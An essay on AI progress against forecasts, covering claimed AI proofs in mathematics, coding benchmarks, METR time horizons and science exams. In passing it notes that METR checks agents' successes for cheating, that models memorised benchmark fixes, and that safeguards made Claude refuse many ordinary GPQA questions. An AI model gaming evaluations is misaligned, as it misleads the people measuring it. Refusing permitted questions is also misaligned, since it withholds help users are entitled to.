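On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's internal model proved that it does not. Scientific American called it the second Millennium problem to be solved. Hassabis had predicted the date roughly correctly but expected a different company to do it.

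The result led to a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one, and OpenAI denied the allegations. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces Buckmaster and Alpöge's work to a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun, and notes that OpenAI wrote its whole result in Lean. The dispute is therefore about how much the model's proof relied on other people's ideas, and its outcome won't affect the proof's correctness.

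Then, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The hypothesis is about prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer among larger numbers. Near a large number *n*, about one number in ln(*n*) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. Adding up these chances for every number from 2 to a million gives an estimate of about 78,630 primes, which is about 130 more than the actual count of 78,498.

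The Riemann hypothesis limits how large this error can get. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number, one with a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another. The function equals 0 at infinitely many inputs, called zeros. Some zeros are easy to describe and don't matter here. Each of the others adds a ripple to the error in the prime count, and the zero's real part determines how fast the ripple grows as one counts further.

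In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all these other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the error grows little faster than the square root of the number counted up to, and at a million it is at most about 550. A zero with a real part of 0.8 would instead produce ripples that grow like the 0.8 power of that number, which at a million is about 63,000. Computers had checked trillions of zeros and found that every one had a real part of 1/2, but, as with the olympiad's blackboard problem, checking cases does not prove the claim for all of them.

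In August 2026, another Claude model raised the known minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. It tried 650 ideas that failed before it found one that worked. The result did not settle the hypothesis, which allows no zeros off the line, because it still left room for infinitely many.

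### How to check 17 million lines

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Reading a proof this long would take a person many years, but nobody has to, because Lean checks proofs by computer.

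A Lean proof starts from definitions and a few basic assumptions, called axioms. Each later step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. A small program called the kernel checks the steps one at a time and rejects the proof if any fails. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the steps, and however persuasive they look, so it avoids the weakness of the AI markers at the olympiad.

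The kernel can't check whether a formal statement expresses what people meant to prove. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes, but mistakenly defines a prime as any number with at least two divisors. Every number above 1 fits that definition, so Lean would accept a proof that shows only that there are infinitely many numbers above 1. People therefore need to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, and check that the proof uses no extra axioms. This is a small job for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement takes only a few lines in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that Lean users have built over years.

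The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib checked the proof within a day. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement of "full confidence" that it is correct. The proof's length is less unusual than it sounds. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to verify that theorem, although mathematicians already had a proof they could read, completed decades earlier.

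### Specialists were surprised too

Three months before the proof, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. Anthropic also said then that it didn't expect the techniques behind its August result to lead to a proof. Both statements were reasonable accounts of that result, but anyone who took them to mean that a proof was far away was soon shown to be wrong.

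Forecasters did no better. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Metaculus forecast for a proof was 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He notes that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026. Claude was also wrong, putting the chance of a proof at 0.05% when someone asked it about a 40-day window around that time.

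People who believe that AI usually fails on hard open problems in mathematics are still right. Companies announce their successes but seldom mention the problems their models failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives a fairer picture. It tested five AI systems on 68 Erdős problems that were chosen for their difficulty and still open in August 2026. Each system had a budget of $300 per problem and had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra, which scores 98% on Tier 4, solved two of the problems (3%). Solving two such problems at that price would have been astonishing in 2024.

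Expectations can also overshoot. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, the prediction market odds that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. He thought 5% had been too low, but called the jump an overreaction.

### What is a proof worth if nobody understands it?

TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) described the Riemann proof as unreadable to humans. That takes away much of its value for some mathematicians, who want to know why a statement is true, partly because the ideas in a good proof help with other problems. Mathematicians had the same argument after 1976, when a computer helped prove that four colours are enough for any flat map. William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of his time, later wrote that the unease came from wanting to understand the proof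 and had little to do with doubts about its correctness.

One reply is that the answer is valuable even without an explanation. Number theorists have proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results no longer depend on that assumption. Proofs by people can also be hard to follow. Mowshowitz mentions a separate 940-page attempt by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo, which by Masullo's own account still has problems. Experts might need years to decide whether a manuscript like that is right, with no kernel to check it.

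Alpöge also disputes that the argument is a mystery. In his note, he traces it to a method Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Alpöge found a way to start on the full problem by combining two ideas that worked in a toy case, and he says Claude then went well beyond him. He expects other mathematicians to simplify the proof greatly, perhaps very soon. If they do, the objection will have been mostly about timing, but the critics will have a much stronger case if the shortest version anyone can find still runs to millions of lines.

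This doesn't weaken the claim that AI progress outran expectations, because the forecasters were asked whether AI would solve such problems, not whether people would like the solutions. But it may affect the $1 million prize. The Clay Institute requires publication in a suitable outlet and general acceptance, so someone will probably have to write a proof that mathematicians can read before anyone collects the money.

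## Software engineering: how long a task AI can finish

In spring 2026, LEAP asked when an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Recent progress suggests that all three dates are too late, the public's by far the widest margin. But the question is about tidy test tasks with clear instructions, and AI does much worse on programmers' ordinary work.

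### SWE-bench: fixing real bugs

Programmers report bugs on the code-sharing website GitHub as "issues". SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether AI models can fix them. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, each problem is a real issue that someone has already fixed in one of 12 Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change. A program then runs tests that the model can't see. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others passed before and should still pass, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

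One problem concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that it ignored type hints, the notes programmers write to show what kind of value a variable holds. A hint in the code marked the variable *a* as text, so the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String".

When SWE-bench came out in October 2023, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved about 2% of the problems. Some of the problems were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from the benchmark and published the 500 best (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). By February 2026 the top score on those 500 was 80.9%. Fairer problems explain some of the rise from 2%, but far from all of it.

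Scores then rose only six points in six months, and OpenAI checked whether the models or the test was at fault. Engineers examined 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In the pyreverse problem, the hidden tests require a function named get_annotation, which the bug report never mentions. A model that repairs the diagram but gives its function another name fails. If all 82 or so flawed problems were impossible and the other 418 were sound, the highest fair score would be about 84%, which models had nearly reached.

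Contamination, by contrast, raised scores, because the projects are public and their fixes end up in training data. GPT-5.2 reproduced the programmers' exact fix for one issue when given part of its description, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from another fix. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the test and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro.

On the replacement's 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. A score of 80% is still possible because some of the tests are too lax and pass incomplete fixes, which engineers judged to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. Errors in a coding test can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, whereas errors in FrontierMath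 mostly lowered them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do software tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person took an hour and another took four, the length is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate.

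An AI agent, which is a model with tools for writing and running code, then tries each task six times. Software scores the results, and people check suspicious successes for cheating. METR fits a curve to the agent's results to predict its chance of success on tasks of any length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

The curve is logistic, and METR fits it to the logarithm of task length. This amounts to assuming that

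odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^*k*

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is always shorter.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR figures that the forum user tdo (2025) quoted in *tdko's Shortform*. These horizons give a *k* of about 0.8, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.76. On a task of four and a half hours, GPT-5's predicted chance of success was 36%.

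The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and agents usually finish several times faster. The agent has an even chance of success on average across tasks of that length, but its chances vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

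### From two seconds to 27 hours

GPT-2, the first model in METR's series, had a time horizon of two seconds, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The table continues the series with estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which introduced longer and harder tasks.

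| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, which is a tenfold increase per year. Progress has been fast partly because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers, as it can with code. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that fields without such automatic checks may not have sped up.

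The horizons for individual models are rough estimates. The table lists GPT-5 at 3 hours 34 minutes rather than 2 hours 17 minutes because METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026. The revised set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. With so few long tasks, the 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. People had done only five of those 31 tasks. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists do each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Small choices in the analysis also matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

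The doubling time is more dependable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. A consistent error in those timings could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, all the horizons would double, but the doubling time would stay the same.

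Even so, one doubling may be harder to achieve than another. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of two to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, and that difficulty then rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the progress since 2025 more impressive than it looks on the graph.

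### What the public expected

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked panelists about METR's time horizon at 80% success. The best model at the start had a horizon of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The first two columns of forecasts below come from the Forecasting Research Institute. The last column shows the doubling time that would take the horizon from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours in the middle of the forecast year.

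| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 3 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 19 months |

Eight hours is 2.6 times 3 hours 6 minutes, or 1.37 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that increase would take about five months, so AI would have reached eight-hour tasks around October 2026.

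That calculation uses the growth rate for 50% success to answer a question about 80% success. METR describes the two trends as very similar, and earlier figures support this. The best 80% horizon rose from GPT-5's 25 minutes in August 2025 to 3 hours 6 minutes nine months later, doubling about every three months. METR revised its tasks in between, which probably exaggerates the rise. If the revision lengthened GPT-5's 80% horizon by as much as its 50% horizon, the doubling time was about four months.

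AI may nevertheless have missed the October date. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is the length of task that AI can finish with 50% success. The record at 50% was about five and a half times the record at 80% in August 2025, and about eight times in April 2026. Dividing 27 hours by those ratios gives only three and a half to five hours at 80%, though the ratio may differ for the newer tasks. Estimates of METR horizons based on models' scores on other tests are higher, at roughly six to nine hours.

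Even with this uncertainty, the public's 2037 forecast looks too late. If each doubling after May 2026 took a whole year, AI would still reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The forecast can't be proved wrong until a model gets there, but it would be right only if progress almost stopped. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 has already proved too low, since the Mythos preview passed it by a few minutes in May.

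People who follow the measure professionally have also found it hard to predict. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. With the horizon at 27 hours in November, the original forecast looks about right.

### Do people misjudge exponential growth?

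The three groups nearly agreed on how long a task AI would be able to finish at the end of 2026, but they differed by up to nine years on when it would finish tasks less than three times as long. People who underestimate exponential growth would produce this pattern, because their error starts small and becomes very large.

In 1975 the psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people numbers and graphs that grew exponentially and asked them to extend the growth by intuition. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with things that grow. Someone who makes this mistake sees the length of task AI can finish go from one hour to two to four, and expects about six next instead of eight.

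A straight-line projection gives a rough idea of how much of the gap this could explain. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the best 80% horizon rose from 25 minutes to 1.5 hours, or about eight minutes a month. At that rate, it would reach eight hours in the middle of 2030. That is the experts' median year, so treating the growth as linear could account for their whole forecast, though they may have reached the same date by other reasoning. It can't account for the public's forecast, which is seven years later. Many members of the public must have expected progress to slow down, or found the question hard to relate to anything they knew.

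As of November 2026, METR's doubling time showed no slowdown, though it had been reasonable to expect one. The blog post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributed the fast pace partly to the growing use of reinforcement learning, and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the computing budget. A company can multiply its spending on an item many times over only while that item is a small part of its budget.

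The public expects at least one development in this field sooner than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts of when three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth at least $10 billion. The public's median forecast was the end of 2031, a year earlier than the experts' and two years earlier than the superforecasters'. This may be partly because tiny, highly valuable companies are easier to imagine than an 80% time horizon.

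### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that scores the answer. They also require no knowledge of a particular company or its code, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. A programmer who has worked on the same system for years might need far less time.

AI companies have begun to measure how well agents do their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, estimates how often agents complete research tasks without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the figures. The estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks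 that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such data to argue that METR's graph badly misleads people. At 80% success, the horizon on real work was only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, according to the summary in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Estimates based on METR's measure were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap may arise because employees ask agents for things that are vague or impossible. They also probably hand over harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But it is hard to explain all of such a large gap this way, and anyone who takes "27 hours" to mean that AI can do three days of a programmer's ordinary work will expect far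 too much.

AI is particularly weak at work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best recent model came close to the required standard, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Epoch AI gave some of its own staff's work to six models, including the two that led its general index of AI ability. None met the standard it expects of an employee, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

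Maintainers may also reject code that passes every test. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) mentions that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was of poor quality or broke a project's conventions. Tests check what code does now, but maintainers also care whether other people will be able to understand and change it later.

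In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial to find out whether AI made programmers faster. It recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. It made them 19% slower, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

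The 19% slowdown was measured with AI tools from early 2025. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although neither result ruled out zero effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger because many developers kept some tasks out of the study rather than risk having to do them without AI, and those were likely the tasks on which it helped most.

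The view that AI can do almost no freelance work was justified in 2025 but is now badly outdated. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as game development, architecture and animation, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. When the index was introduced in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The best agent still fails at most of the projects, and the index covers much more than programming, so it is weak evidence about coding in particular.

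### Why better code is hard to see

Most people see only finished software. If an AI agent had fixed the pyreverse bug, users would have seen "a : String" in their diagrams, just as they did after a person fixed it. Good code often prevents problems, such as crashes or leaked passwords, so users have nothing to notice. If AI lets a company write the same app in half the time, its costs fall, but the app looks the same to users.

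Someone who doesn't write code can ask an agent for a small program and watch it work. This is probably the best direct evidence available to them, but it reveals little about long tasks. To test a 27-hour horizon, they would need a task of that length and a way to tell whether the result was sound. Seeing the program run wouldn't be enough, since trained maintainers reject code that passes its tests.

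The change is much more obvious within AI companies. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers' agents can cost up to $23,000 a day to run. Someone who works this way notices when a new model can finish jobs that the last one couldn't.

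People outside the field mostly know about this progress from METR's graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that engineers, researchers and businesspeople share it constantly. By February 2026 it had reached local radio, and Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months. The seven-month figure is the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can finish, and its chance of finishing any one task rises by less. On GPT-5's curve, doubling the task length at which a model succeeds half the time would raise its chance on a task of 2 hours 17 minutes from 50% to 64%.

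## Graduate-level science questions: a test outsiders cannot mark

Someone who can't write code can at least run a program that an AI agent has written, but they can't tell whether a chatbot has correctly answered a hard question in chemistry or genetics unless they know the subject. GPQA, short for "A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark", is a set of such questions. When David Rein and seven colleagues released it in 2023, the AI model GPT-4 scored 39%. AI overtook a group of PhD scientists on the hardest part of the test in September 2024, and the top score on that part is now over 96%.

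### How GPQA's makers wrote and checked the questions

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA, a set of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. One of GPQA's makers explains how the questions were written and tested in a post on New York University's website. An expert took roughly half an hour to write each question. A second expert in the same field tried to answer it and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a third expert tried the new version. Three skilled people from outside the field then tried it, with unlimited use of the web and large bonuses for correct answers. They spent more than 35 minutes per question on average. The project cost about $120,000.

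The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly and the outsiders 34%. Guessing would give 25%. If a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 34% corresponds to a *k* of 12%, so even after all their searching, the outsiders did about as well as someone who knew the answer to one question in eight and guessed the rest. For the experts, *k* is 53%.

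The experts' score was low partly because some questions had mistakes. GPQA reports that in a quarter of the cases where an expert's answer differed from the question writer's, the expert described making an error. Counting those cases as agreement raises the experts' score from 65% to 74%, so up to 26% of the questions may be flawed.

The makers therefore selected a cleaner and harder set of 198 questions, called Diamond. A question qualified if both checking experts had answered it correctly, or if one had and the other had made a clear mistake. It also had to be one that no more than one of the three outsiders had answered correctly. Most of the GPQA scores that AI companies publish are for Diamond.

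### Two chemists leave a laboratory

Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models, reproduces some example questions. In one, you overhear two chemists leaving a laboratory where they make new compounds. One complains that the compounds are "on top of each other". You have to decide whether this most likely means that the compounds have similar polarities, similar boiling points or similar effects on polarised light, or that they are sticking together through weak attractions between molecules.

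The right answer is similar polarities, though an outsider might well choose the weak attractions, since that answer has things literally on top of each other. Chemists often separate a mixture by putting a spot of it on a coated plate and letting a liquid creep up the plate. The liquid carries each compound a distance that depends largely on the compound's polarity, or how unevenly electric charge is spread over the molecule. Two compounds with similar polarities travel about the same distance, so their spots overlap and the chemist can't separate them.

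An outsider will know every word in the question and can look up each of the four options online, but still has to know which laboratory routine the chemist is complaining about. Anyone who has spent a month in such a laboratory would know at once.

### From 39% to 96%

In May 2024, GPT-4o answered about half of the Diamond questions correctly. On 12 September, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, an early reasoning model. It averaged 77%, with 93% in physics but only 65% in chemistry. Experts with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited to take the test scored just under 70%, according to a *Nature* article quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. OpenAI said that outscoring them did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. Vals AI measured a lower score for o1, 73%, which is still above the experts' score.

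The date when AI passed the experts depends on which experts are used for comparison. The 65% expert score comes from the full set of questions, including the faulty ones, though some pages compare it with models' scores on Diamond. LabIndex, a site that collects benchmark results, reports that the experts who checked the questions scored 81.3% on Diamond alone. That score is partly a result of how the questions were selected, since each was included only if at least one of the two experts answered it correctly. Models passed that score in spring 2025, when o3 scored 84%. The experts OpenAI recruited are the fairest comparison because their answers weren't used to choose the questions.

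The highest score so far comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, which runs the test independently of the developers.

| Model released | Model | Diamond score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | GPQA's makers |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 50% | Vals AI |
| September 2024 | o1 | 77% | OpenAI |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 87% | Epoch AI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 92% | Vals AI |
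| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95% | Vals AI |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96% | Artificial Analysis |

The test is now saturated. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models, and the ten best models on its final list scored within about five questions of one another. Cheap, fast models do almost as well as the largest. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 94% and took about nine seconds per question, while the human experts took roughly 15 minutes.

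### Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised as GPQA became too easy. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. The organisers first tried each question on several frontier models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 such attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that passed, and after human experts reviewed these, 2,500 made up the public exam. Mathematics accounts for 41% of it, while biology and medicine, physics, and chemistry together make up 27%. Only about a quarter of the questions are multiple choice. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

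When Humanity's Last Exam launched in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 about 8%. GPT-5 reached 25% that summer. The exam's makers had written that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was slightly too optimistic. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives 48.4% as the record on 12 February 2026, and around 90% as the score for human experts in their own fields. Claude Opus 5.5 now has the best independently measured score, 61.4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

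The low starting scores exaggerate how weak the early models were, because the organisers had removed the questions those models got right. A later model that was no better overall, but made different mistakes, would have scored higher on the remaining questions. That could explain a few points of the rise, but not a rise from 8% to 61% on questions that mostly require the model to produce its own answer.

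### Why an outsider can't tell

GPQA came close to testing whether outsiders can mark answers to graduate-level science questions. The outsiders had four candidate answers to each question, one of them correct, along with access to the web and a financial incentive to try hard. They picked the correct answer about a third of the time. Someone who reads a single answer from a chatbot usually has less time and less incentive to check it.

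The chatbot also gives an explanation, which could help. A reader who doubts the account of the two chemists can look up how the coated plates work and confirm it. But a chatbot could instead explain that molecules attract one another weakly and clump together, which is a real phenomenon that a search would also confirm. The reader can check that each statement in an explanation is true and still not know whether the explanation answers the question.

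A model's stated confidence has been a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Humanity's Last Exam asked each model how sure it was of every answer and compared that with how often it was right. A model that claims 90% confidence throughout and gets 10% right is off by 80 points. Most of the models tested were off by more than 70 points, and GPT-5 was off by 50.

Comparing the chatbot's answers with one's own research works badly as well. Suppose a person gets a share *p* of the questions right and a model gets *q* right, and that their mistakes are unrelated and spread evenly over the three wrong options. They will choose the same answer on a share

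*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/3

of the questions. An outsider who gets 34% right would agree with GPT-4 on 27% of them and with GPT-6 Astra on 34%. On a set of 20 questions, that is about five agreements with the old model and seven with the new one. The outsider would hardly notice that the model had gone from mostly wrong to almost always right, and would disagree with the better model most of the time. A scientist who gets 70% right would see agreement double, from 33% to 68%. In practice people and models probably fall for some of the same tempting wrong answers. This would raise the outsider's agreement with GPT-4 and make the improvement even harder to see.

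Nearly everyone, including scientists, is an outsider for most of these questions. A geneticist can mark answers about genetics but is little better than anyone else at marking the one about the chemists. In 2024 Andrew White, a chemist at the non-profit research organisation FutureHouse, similarly said that o1 suited experts better than novices, because a novice couldn't tell when a laboratory procedure written by the model was nonsense.

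Nobody seems to have had laypeople mark current models' answers to GPQA questions, or surveyed them on how many such questions AI can answer. Any lag in public expectations in this field is therefore only an inference from how hard the answers are to judge.

Even people who could judge them didn't always see steady progress. White said soon after o1's release that observers had been surprised and disappointed by how little chatbots had improved at helping with scientific work since GPT-4. The best Diamond scores had risen by more than ten points in that time. The specialists did notice o1, but either they had overlooked a real improvement before it, or ten points on a multiple-choice exam had made little difference to their work.

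### What a score of 96% is evidence of

On a multiple-choice test, a model can find the right answer without being able to work it out. One of GPQA's expert checkers said that a solver could answer a quantum computing question by ruling out the options that broke certain conditions, without doing the calculation. Guessing matters much less at high scores. By the same formula as before, a score of 96% corresponds to knowing about 95% of the answers. The scores on Humanity's Last Exam also show that models can do a good deal without options to choose from.

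LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or 16 of them, may be invalid. A model that guessed on those 16 and answered all the others correctly would get about 186 right. GPT-6 Astra has the best score, about 191, which may therefore be higher than it should be.

The estimate may be too high, but a flawed question can still have a recognisable answer. The quantum computing question, for example, misused a term and had an error in a formula, yet a physicist told GPQA's makers that the intended answer was still clear. In a post on the NYU site, they point out that above a certain level, models gain points mainly by predicting question writers' mistakes. The last few points on Diamond are therefore weak evidence of scientific ability.

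The third possibility is contamination, since GPQA's questions and answers are public. Epoch AI ran its own tests on models from eight developers and found no significant differences from the published scores, which seven of the developers had reported themselves. GPT-5, for instance, scored 85.7% according to OpenAI and 84.5% in Epoch AI's test. Companies are therefore unlikely to be exaggerating, but a model that had memorised the answers would do equally well in both tests. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) mention the subtler problem that developers sometimes train models for a benchmark, much as schools coach students for an entrance exam.

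In mathematics, scores also rose on problems that models can't have seen, such as those of the 2026 olympiad, which is a good reply to this objection. The evidence for science is weaker. Humanity's Last Exam was new to the first models that took it, but the questions are now public, so its makers list later models separately. They have also kept a private set of questions to detect inflated scores. The 61.4% comes from the public exam, so it can't show whether contamination raised the score. Some contamination is likely on both tests, though it would have to be enormous to account for most of the rise.

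Safeguards can also block questions that a model could answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5's score of 93% on Diamond falls to 56% if refusals count as failures. Anthropic's safeguards against misuse had blocked many of the questions, and Vals AI had passed those on to an older Claude model, which must have received at least 37% of the questions. A person who put the same questions to Claude Fable 5 alone would have judged it much less capable than the published score suggests.

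### Answering questions and doing research

Exam success is weak evidence of research ability in science, as it is in mathematics, and the makers of Humanity's Last Exam acknowledge this. Epoch AI tested research ability directly in machine learning, where a computer can run the experiments, and published the trial in October (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both score above 93% on Diamond, each had to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training on text. They had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither Claude nor GPT had seen.

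GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. The researchers put the figure at 15% after accounting for slower training and excluding gains that came from luck. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method didn't help at all.

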